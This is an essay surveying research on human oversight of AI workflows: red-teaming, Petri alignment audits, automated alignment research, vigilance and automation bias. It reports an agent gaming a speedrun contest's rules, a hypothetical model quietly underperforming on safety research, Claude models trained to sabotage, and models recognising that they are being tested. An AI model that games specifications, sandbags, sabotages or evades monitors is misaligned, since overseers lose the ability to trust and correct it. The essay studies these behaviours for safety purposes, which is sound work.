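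An agent can also misjudge a result it produced itself. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. Fable also broke the intended rules, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not, and people had to do a lot of regrading to separate the real gain from the rest.

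Li and colleagues tested whether one AI model could catch another's cheating by reading its research log. They collected 169 logs that contained cheating, most of it planted. In a typical log, the model had to find the one cheat among 264 commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combined the share of cheats found with the share of accusations that were correct. Every log contained a cheat, so the test doesn't show how often a model would accuse an honest researcher.

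AI judges did better at spotting some flaws in the benchmarks that Li and colleagues' agent built. One judge found that the answers had leaked into files the test-takers could read. Another found that a file the agent cited as a textbook chapter was a university website's home page. Neither problem would have shown up in the scores, since a question with a leaked answer looks like an easy question. The judges had a list of qualities to assess, but nobody had told them about these faults.

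Some errors raise the score, so an optimiser will favour them. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, covers agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks. Most solutions contained a methodological error. A common one was letting information from the test data into training, and solutions with this error tended to have higher reported accuracy.

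People also miss such errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined two carefully maintained public rankings of AI agents. On one customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, so about half of its attempts went ungraded and counted as failures. Grading them closed the gap. The wrong score had looked plausible, and no program had reported an error. A closed loop that used this score as a metric would have penalised agents for how they ended conversations.

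To settle the matter, an experiment would have to put an unexpected oddity in an agent's own results, give no hint that anything was wrong, and compare how often agents and experienced researchers stopped to ask about it. None of these experiments quite does this.

### An agent that holds back

Suppose a model had ethical doubts about some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and put in less effort without saying so. This kind of anomaly would be especially hard to notice. Difficult research often fails anyway, so an automated monitor could easily mistake the poor work for an ordinary failure. People who knew what the model could normally do might notice the difference, though they could miss it too.

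Once somebody suspected that a model performed differently on safety research, a program could test for it. The program would give the model matched tasks, describe some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable, and compare the results.

A company that hands its safety research to AI agents depends on their willingness to do the work as well as their ability. If the agents tried less hard, improvement would slow without any visible fault in the process. Toyota never had to consider this risk with its looms, because a loom has no preferences about the cloth it weaves.

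### When human judges are wrong too

All these trials relied on a person or a benchmark being able to recognise good research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that recognising good research may be impossible for the most important questions in alignment. They imagine a laboratory in which each generation of agents helps decide whether the next is safe to use. Their argument doesn't require the agents to be dishonest.

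Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model would do serious harm if it had the chance, because giving it the chance would be dangerous. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't catch.

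Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model being studied that it is being tested for hidden aims.

Combining many results into one conclusion is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, much like the reviewers in Wang's simulation whose judgments were linked. They can also produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

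In most fields, repeated testing eventually exposes errors that everyone has missed. The factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied had 22 faults that surprised their designers, all discovered after the machines went into service. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on repeated testing in this way, since the first clear sign of a mistake might be a disaster.

Much of this applies to human researchers too, as the paper acknowledges. It is therefore a reason to worry about alignment research in general, but it supports keeping people involved only if agents' errors are harder to catch than human ones. So far, people who looked closely have caught many of the agents' errors. Kirgis and colleagues' graders quickly saw what was wrong with the agents' papers, and Epoch's researchers found the inflated results. Yet such studies can only include errors that somebody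 caught, so they can't show how many were missed. Human review also has serious weaknesses when people have to watch machines for long periods.

The main reply is that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discussed both sides in the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* Carlsmith was most worried about conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a far more capable model would behave in a situation nobody can test, because neither experiments nor proofs can settle disputes about it. Empirical work, in which researchers train a model, measure what it does and try to repeat the result, is much easier to check, and agents that do it well could help with conceptual work. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for their topic, where researchers can use benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix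 works.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to handle much of the empirical work. They disagree with the more optimistic view mainly about how cleanly the two kinds of work can be separated. Even a routine experiment involves choices about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous answer. Wen and colleagues' trial is a small example of the problem. Its task looked as well defined as any in the field, but the agents still found ways to raise the score that nobody had foreseen.

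Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with the help of agents. Since the first team would know where every error was, it could identify the ones reviewers missed. Running the experiment with human reviewers alone, agents alone and both together would show which errors each tends to overlook.

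## Comparisons of human and automated red-teaming

Researchers have already run experiments like the one Bowkis and colleagues suggest, but in red-teaming, a related kind of safety work. A red team looks for ways a system fails or misbehaves so that its developers can fix them. With an AI model, this usually means giving it difficult or manipulative requests and recording what it does.

### What a red team produces

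A red team produces a list of failures, ideally with a record of each one. Developers can then retrain the model and keep some of the records as tests for later models. The list grows when the team finds either more examples of a known kind of failure or a new kind. A red-teaming workflow is improving if it keeps finding new kinds of failure and adding them to later tests.

The most common metric, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that make the model misbehave. Suppose one team makes 1,000 attempts and gets 300 examples of a model flattering its user, a success rate of 30%. Another team makes 1,000 attempts and gets only 30 failures, a rate of 3%, but they are of six kinds, one of which nobody had seen before. The second team has learned more despite its lower success rate.

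*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 interview study of 22 practitioners, mostly academics, found that 20 described red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how much of the space they covered as well as their success rate, and four warned that the prompts in a large set can differ by only a few words. The remaining two practitioners treated red-teaming as detecting content already defined as harmful, which leaves little room for finding new kinds of failure.

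### Success rates on a public platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges over 400 days on Crucible, a public website where users try to make protected language models break their rules. Users could type messages by hand or write a program to send them, and the researchers inferred which method they had used from the timing and content of the messages.

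| Approach to a challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Both | 63.1% |

Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones averaged eight, so much of automation's advantage probably came from making more attempts. People who succeeded by hand were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. But few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve in two minutes, so the automated group had harder challenges. Its users were probably also more skilled, which would raise its success rate. Manual users had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges, though on some of these only a handful of users had automated anything.

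"Automated" here means that a person wrote a program, so the study compares people with and without a tool. The platform set the goal of every challenge in advance and used software to check whether a user had reached it, so nobody could get credit for finding a failure that the platform's designers hadn't thought of.

### More findings and different findings

Penetration tests are more open-ended, which leaves more room for unexpected findings. A tester tries to get into a computer network with its owner's permission and reports any weaknesses they find. The targets are ordinary networks, so the results may not carry over to AI models.

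*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents in tests of a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second overall. Two of the 11 weaknesses it reported were false, while eight of the ten professionals reported no false ones. Some versions of that agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Several agents built by others ended their tests early, one in under 20 minutes, while the professionals kept finding weaknesses throughout their time.

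The ranking compares individuals, but the ten people together found 49 different weaknesses. Nobody found more than 13, and most weaknesses were found by only one or two people. A company deciding whether to replace a whole team would need to know how many different weaknesses ten runs of the agent would find, but Lin and colleagues ran two versions of it once each.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues came closer to answering this in *Beyond Automation* (2026). They matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent to work with. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a network, and the researchers also ran the agent alone.

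| | 20 unaided people | 20 people with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per tester | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Different findings in total | 62 | 104 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted area | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The AI-assisted group had more variety in total, but its members tended to follow the same path. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal network got in at the same point. Two unaided testers got in by another route that no AI-assisted tester managed to use. Unaided testers made 16 findings that the AI-assisted group missed, and experts rated 11 of them high or critical in severity. An unaided tester also got the highest individual score.

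These results favour keeping some people who work without the AI, but they don't prove that such people are necessary. Another 20 AI-assisted testers might have made some of the 16 missing findings. The totals also imply that the agent working alone made eight findings that all 40 people missed. It used an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might have reached the internal network.

The AI cost about 5% of what the participants were paid, but it gave experts more findings to check. They examined 411 claimed findings from the AI-assisted group and rejected about 26%, compared with 139 from the other group, of which they rejected about 19%.

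### How an automated audit works

Developers use a similar kind of open-ended search, called an alignment audit, to look for bad tendencies in AI models, such as deceiving users. One widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has since used it to assess every new Claude model, and it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in 2026. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which works roughly like this:

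1. A person writes a seed, a short description of a situation to test, or chooses from more than 170 that come with the tool.
2. An AI model called the auditor turns the seed into a detailed scenario, inventing a user and any documents or software the scenario needs.
3. The auditor talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. It can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities and cites the messages behind each score.
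5. People read the conversations with the most worrying scores and decide what they mean.

A model therefore does the operating and most of the monitoring. People write the seeds and the list of qualities, so they decide most of what the tool looks for. The list includes broad qualities such as "concerning", which let the judge flag behaviour that nobody described in advance. But a person still has to recognise that several odd conversations show a new kind of failure, and write seeds to test for it.

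Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how its researchers develop seeds. They spend most of their time thinking of possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then try rough drafts on a few models, read the results and rewrite the seeds.

That update also shows why reading the conversations matters. Models often realise that they are being tested, so the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. Claude models then mentioned being tested about half as often. Several models also got lower scores for taking drastic action without being asked. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which were less obvious in the realistic scenarios, rather than because the models were behaving better.

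People also improve the judge. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* compared the judge's scores with human ratings and changed the judge to score one quality at a time. A program could make such a change by itself, but people would have to provide the ratings to aim for.

### A case where a person did better

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the human reader adds. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

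The researcher classified all five correctly, while Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but they barely changed the averages. If 1,990 conversations average 3 out of 10 and ten more score the full 10, the overall average rises only to 3.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

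This is good evidence that averages alone weren't enough for the audit, but a program could also pick out the highest scores and pass those conversations to another model. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test that. They also note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had compared them with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of their two harmless models, which misbehaved unusually often. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

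In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, human auditors did not beat the best AI model at judging whether someone had sabotaged a research project. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time. The human auditors had two hours and an AI-written report to help them.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested whether an agent could discover the hidden goal of a specially trained model, a task at which three of four human teams had succeeded. The agent succeeded in 13% of its runs, often failing because it became fixed on an early idea. Combining the results of many runs raised this to 42%, which is only about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed, possibly because the agents kept making the same mistakes or because the program that combined their results didn't recognise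 the right answer.

A second agent in that study searched for bad behaviours without knowing what it was looking for, and found seven of the ten that researchers had planted. It did so by producing many suspicious conversations that a person had to review. One reader commented that the agents had missed two of the most dangerous behaviours, including deliberately doing research poorly.

Planted behaviours let researchers repeat a test as auditors improve. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditor is not told what the behaviours are, so finding one requires some noticing. But someone had to think of all 14, so the benchmark is a weaker test of whether an auditor can find a failure nobody has imagined.

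### Who chooses what to look for

Even a fully automated search starts with someone's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They then took instructions from five real exercises, made 45 versions, and gave each version to the same automated attacker. Across about 21,000 usable attempts on five models, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the factor of 1.31 for changing the target model.

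Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming can't show the absence of harms its instructions don't mention, and that people therefore keep a large influence even when red-teaming is automated. The first point is reasonable, though the experiment didn't count how often unmentioned harms turned up. The second describes current practice more than a permanent limit, since a language model wrote the 45 versions from the human-written originals.

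*AlphaPetri*, a small pilot project, tried to automate the writing of Petri's seeds, arguing that seeds written by people reflect their writers' assumptions. Its program varies and recombines seeds, keeps the ones that work, and gives extra credit for behaviours it has rarely triggered. Four of its 15 seeds made a model behave deceptively, compared with five of 15 written by people, but a sample this small could detect only a very large difference.

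AlphaPetri automates part of the improver's job, but its rewards depend on the qualities that Petri scores. It can therefore more easily find a new way to make a model deceive someone than discover a tendency that Petri doesn't score. The developers plan for people to review the best seeds and add new ones.

### Skill, scale and harm to workers

The strongest case for protecting human red-teamers comes from research on their working conditions. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh et al., 2025) compares red-teaming with content moderation, in which people decide what to remove from online platforms. As harmful posts multiplied, platforms automated moderation to cut costs and handle more posts. Moderators then had to work faster without more support, and many quit or sued. The automated systems also flagged harmless posts, which gave moderators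 more to review, and missed serious cases such as hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

Zhang and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat this by treating human time as a cost to minimise. Moderators developed expertise in areas such as terrorism by handling many cases. If programs take over similar work in red-teaming, fewer people will learn to recognise the subtle cases that the programs miss. Companies would also lose people who can judge whether the automated tests make sense. The researchers instead want tools that build skill, such as training material that introduces disturbing content gradually, or software that produces variations on an expert's prompt.

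The argument is plausible, and Gan and Gan's model shows how red-teamers could lose skill even in a well-run company. But the argument relies on an analogy with moderators, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether red-teamers lose skill when they use automation. Moderators mostly apply existing rules, while red-teamers are supposed to find problems the rules don't cover, so the two jobs may depend on practice in different ways.

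One argument for automation is scale. In the Petri 2.0 tests, each model went through 362 conversations. If a person spent half an hour on each, testing one model would take 181 hours, or more than four working weeks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says that people can also be inconsistent and overlook some types of attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool meant to cut weeks of work to hours, but its developers acknowledge that they haven't compared the tool's choices with those of human experts.

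Teams that include people can miss risks too. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They blame this partly on organisations that resist change and rarely study their users.

Automation could also spare people from distressing work. Red-teamers may spend their days provoking and reading violent or abusive content, which can cause psychological harm. Programs can do the provoking, but someone usually still reads the results. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the scoring, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm during their own review. A reviewer who reads only the highest-scoring conversations will read less in total, but a larger share of it will be disturbing.

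### The missing record over time

None of these studies follows a red-teaming programme long enough to show whether removing people slows its improvement. Mulla and colleagues have the longest record, but they pooled the data from all 400 days and did not report whether either approach improved. Lin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues each measured performance in only one round of testing, so they could not measure the rate of improvement.

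Petri had 111 seeds in October 2025, 181 in January 2026, and "over 170" according to its current documentation. These counts don't show which seeds exposed a new kind of failure, or whether a person or a program thought of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure, including helping with fraud, that the team had not reported a year earlier. Researchers were still finding new kinds of failure, but the models had also changed, so some of these failures may not have existed the year before.

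Petri's scores can't settle the question. Newer models mostly score better, which could mean that they are safer, that they recognise the tests, or that the seeds no longer target their weaknesses. A useful record would list each new kind of failure with the date, who or what first noticed it, and whether it led to a lasting test. Researchers could then run two programmes on the same series of models for a year or more, one with people writing seeds and reading conversations and one without, and compare how many new kinds of failure each found.

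## Experiments on people who watch machines

In many automated workflows, people still check the machine's work. A committee at Man Group approves each trading signal, and in Petri's audits people read the conversations with the most worrying scores. These checks work only if the people notice when something is wrong. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people do this.

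### Watching for submarines

During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The radar operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched their screens, the more often they missed blips. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of this research, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

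Mackworth moved the job into a laboratory with the Clock Test, in which volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

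*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

People also catch a larger share of signals when signals are common, so as a machine's errors become rarer, the person monitoring it will probably catch a smaller share of them.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report signals, or stop looking. Suppose an inspector catches 76% of faulty parts while wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones. If the inspector becomes more cautious and flags only 1% of sound parts, the standard model of signal detection implies that they will catch only 37% of the faulty ones, even though their eyesight is unchanged. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory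 found this kind of shift toward caution in the 1960s, while other experiments found that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals.

A company can reduce reluctance to report problems by making reports easy and safe, as Toyota tries to do with its cord, but that won't help when an inspector is daydreaming.

Mackworth's volunteers had a dull task, and performance sometimes declines less on richer ones. In several experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. Mackworth's volunteers also knew exactly what to look for, and an anomaly that nobody has described in advance is probably harder to notice than a double step. When signals can appear in several places, people concentrate on the places where they expect them.

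### The job that automation leaves behind

The best-known argument about using people as monitors is in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Reed (2020) reproduced the paper's opening in *When /bin/sh Strikes Back*, a talk for software engineers.

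Taking over requires skill. When an experienced operator adjusts an industrial process, the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced operator overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may become inexperienced again. The organisation in Gan and Gan's model accepts this loss to save money. But people have to take over when something unusual is happening, and they need more skill than normal to handle it.

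Bainbridge's argument also applies to people who improve a workflow. She thought operators could devise new strategies for unusual situations only if they understood the process, and that they gained this understanding by running it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice would not replace that experience. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes a passage in which she reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills their successors would never have had the chance to learn.

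She also doubted the usual remedies. An alarm can monitor the machine, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A company can make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

The paper is mostly argument, with few measurements, and it concerns plants and aircraft where someone may have to take control immediately. An engineer investigating last month's defects can take longer and doesn't need to operate the controls by hand. Bainbridge's point about understanding therefore applies better to people who improve a workflow than her point about manual skill does. The point about understanding concerns human knowledge, so it would matter less in a workflow where a program could investigate unusual situations by itself.

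### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Later researchers studied people who had other work to do while a machine ran. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which means checking a machine too little, and the related problem of automation bias, which means relying too heavily on its advice. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag and to follow its wrong recommendations.

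Complacency appeared when people had several tasks and their manual work competed with the machine for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

Mackworth's volunteers missed signals when they had almost nothing else to do, but giving a bored monitor a second job could replace one problem with another, since these participants missed signals while they had plenty to do. Knight Capital's staff left 97 warning emails unread when they had other work and no reason to think the emails mattered.

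Some of what looks like complacency may be sensible. If a machine makes one error in 10,000 cases and a person's other work goes wrong every day, the other work deserves most of the attention. But people usually learn how reliable a machine is from its ordinary performance, and they may learn little from that about how it will behave when conditions change.

### Doctors on days without AI

A study of Polish doctors measured something close to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some dates and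 not on others. The researchers mainly compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

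In the last row of the table, doctors using the software found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. The software may have been partly making up for a decline that it had caused. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate whether the software was on or off.

An observational study can't settle this, because nobody randomly assigned some clinics to get the software and others to go without. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. That freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not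 adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, perhaps because those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after using AI.

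A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly different from their starting rate.

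This result doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also tested something different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is removed.

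In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

If the Polish decline was real, a lapse in attention seems a more likely cause than lost skill, because three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The distinction matters to a company that keeps people as a backup, because people may start paying attention again soon after the machine breaks down, but they can't quickly regain a lost skill.

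### When a pair beats the better of the two

Most organisations that keep people in an AI workflow want them to use the AI's output and improve on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences using the effect size Hedges' *g*, where 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher than the other's.

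On average the pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But an organisation could also use the AI by itself, so a stricter test is whether the pair beats whichever of the two is better alone:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
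| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

Each review is either real or fake, so overruling the AI corrects an error if the AI was wrong and creates one if it was right. People therefore improve on the AI's accuracy only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. If they overruled it on 20 of every 100 reviews, for example, the fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% would mean that they corrected 8 errors and introduced 12. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this directly.

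If they are right, human approval adds least in work that machines already do better than people, which is where companies may be most tempted to rely on it. Approval could still be worth having if people caught a few very serious errors, because an average score may count a catastrophe the same as a trivial mistake.

The experiments were from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the AI was older and less capable than current models. An update covering 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) had a similar result. People paired with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI by itself.

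AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they acknowledge was too few to establish how accurate the agents were.

### Better models, same grades

If the person limits what a person and a model can achieve together, a stronger model may not improve the result. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with either one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Merali also had the models do some of the tasks alone, choosing only analysis and writing tasks that required no other software.

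People without AI averaged 3.52 on those tasks, and people with AI averaged 4.34. The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. But people using the best models got about 4.35, no better than people using the weakest. People using AI therefore scored higher than the weaker models' own answers, which got between 3.3 and 3.7, but lower than the stronger models' answers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people spent per task by about 8%.

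Merali concludes that people actively made the best models' answers worse. The grades don't prove this, because the participants were not reviewing finished answers. They worked with a chatbot and may have asked it for help with only parts of a task, so some may never have seen the complete answer the model could have given. Either way, they lost money, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30, and the best models' own answers would usually have received that grade.

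The graders might also have been too impressed by polished AI writing, which would make the grades for the models' own work too high. Most participants came from an online research platform and had never met the clients or managers whose problems they were solving. An employee who knows that a client distrusts one of the data sources could add information that no model had been given.

An earlier trial had a different result. Merali (2024), in a paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators the same choice of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in computing power raised the grades of their finished translations by 0.18 standard deviations, so people don't always cancel out the gains from a better model. Translators may recognise a good translation more easily than consultants recognise a good report, which would fit Vaccaro and colleagues'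 suggestion about when people know whom to trust.

### Approving outputs and investigating the process

In nearly all these experiments, people dealt with cases one at a time. They looked for a signal, examined a patient, or accepted or changed an answer. In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. A monitor does the same job, so the results are a good reason to doubt that a person who approves every output will catch many errors when the machine is usually better at the task.

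Improving a machine is a different job from watching it. Once the engineer at the computer factory tightened the loose screws on the placer's camera head, the machine would stop making that error, whether or not anyone inspected the next board.

Suppose an automated workflow produces 500 wrong results a month. A reviewer who checks every result and catches 60% of the errors lets 200 through each month, for as long as the workflow runs. An investigator checks no individual results, but each month finds and removes causes responsible for a fifth of the remaining errors:

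| Month | Errors left with a reviewer | Errors left with an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 256 |
| 5 | 200 | 164 |
| 12 | 200 | 34 |

The reviewer improves performance immediately, while the investigator makes it improve faster over time. These numbers are invented, and in practice causes become harder to find as the easy ones run out. A reviewer might also notice a pattern and report it, but someone who has to approve hundreds of results a day has little time to ask why some are wrong.

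Research on vigilance gives some reason to expect investigators to notice more than monitors do. Investigators choose where to look, may find something more often than a monitor does during a long watch, and learn whether their changes worked. Frequent signals and feedback both helped people in the laboratory. But this is an inference from much simpler tasks, and an investigator can also become fixed on a wrong explanation.

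Researchers have hardly tested it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those pairs slightly outperformed whichever of the two did better alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. Dividing a task also differs from investigating how a process works.

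The experiments gave people little chance to show what Toyota values in them. Researchers generally have to decide what counts as a good answer before they can score it, so a participant who noticed that the question was wrong, or that the machine always failed on Mondays, would usually get no credit. The best evidence about investigation comes from cases without a proper comparison group, such as the staff at Toyota's Honsha plant who drew the inside of a machine, or the one researcher who identified Anthropic's sabotaging models. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or an organisation's performance in the longer term. Merali's tasks took about 26 minutes each, which is too short to measure a rate of improvement.

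## Choosing where people should stay

A company that wants its people to investigate problems instead of approving outputs has to decide where in the workflow to put them. It can keep a person at one step and remove people from the next, so it makes sense to decide one step at a time.

### Five questions for each step

1. Can the organisation score success without dispute? A crash settles whether a fuzzer has found a bug, but nothing settles so cleanly whether a research paper is good.
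2. Do the surroundings change? If they do, last year's score may miss this year's main problem.
3. Do failures show themselves? A camera that can't find its pattern stops the machine, while an AI model that lies convincingly stops nothing.
4. What does a missed failure cost, and can anyone undo the damage?
5. Could a person at this step notice a failure? That depends on what they see and how much time they have.

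An organisation can take people out of a step if its score is undisputed, its surroundings are stable, and its failures are obvious and do little damage. If failures are hidden and damaging but a person could notice them, someone should monitor the step. If nobody there could notice them, keeping a person at the step reassures everyone without reducing the risk. The organisation would do better to build a tool that exposes the failures, as AddressSanitizer does for memory errors, or to limit how much harm the step can do.

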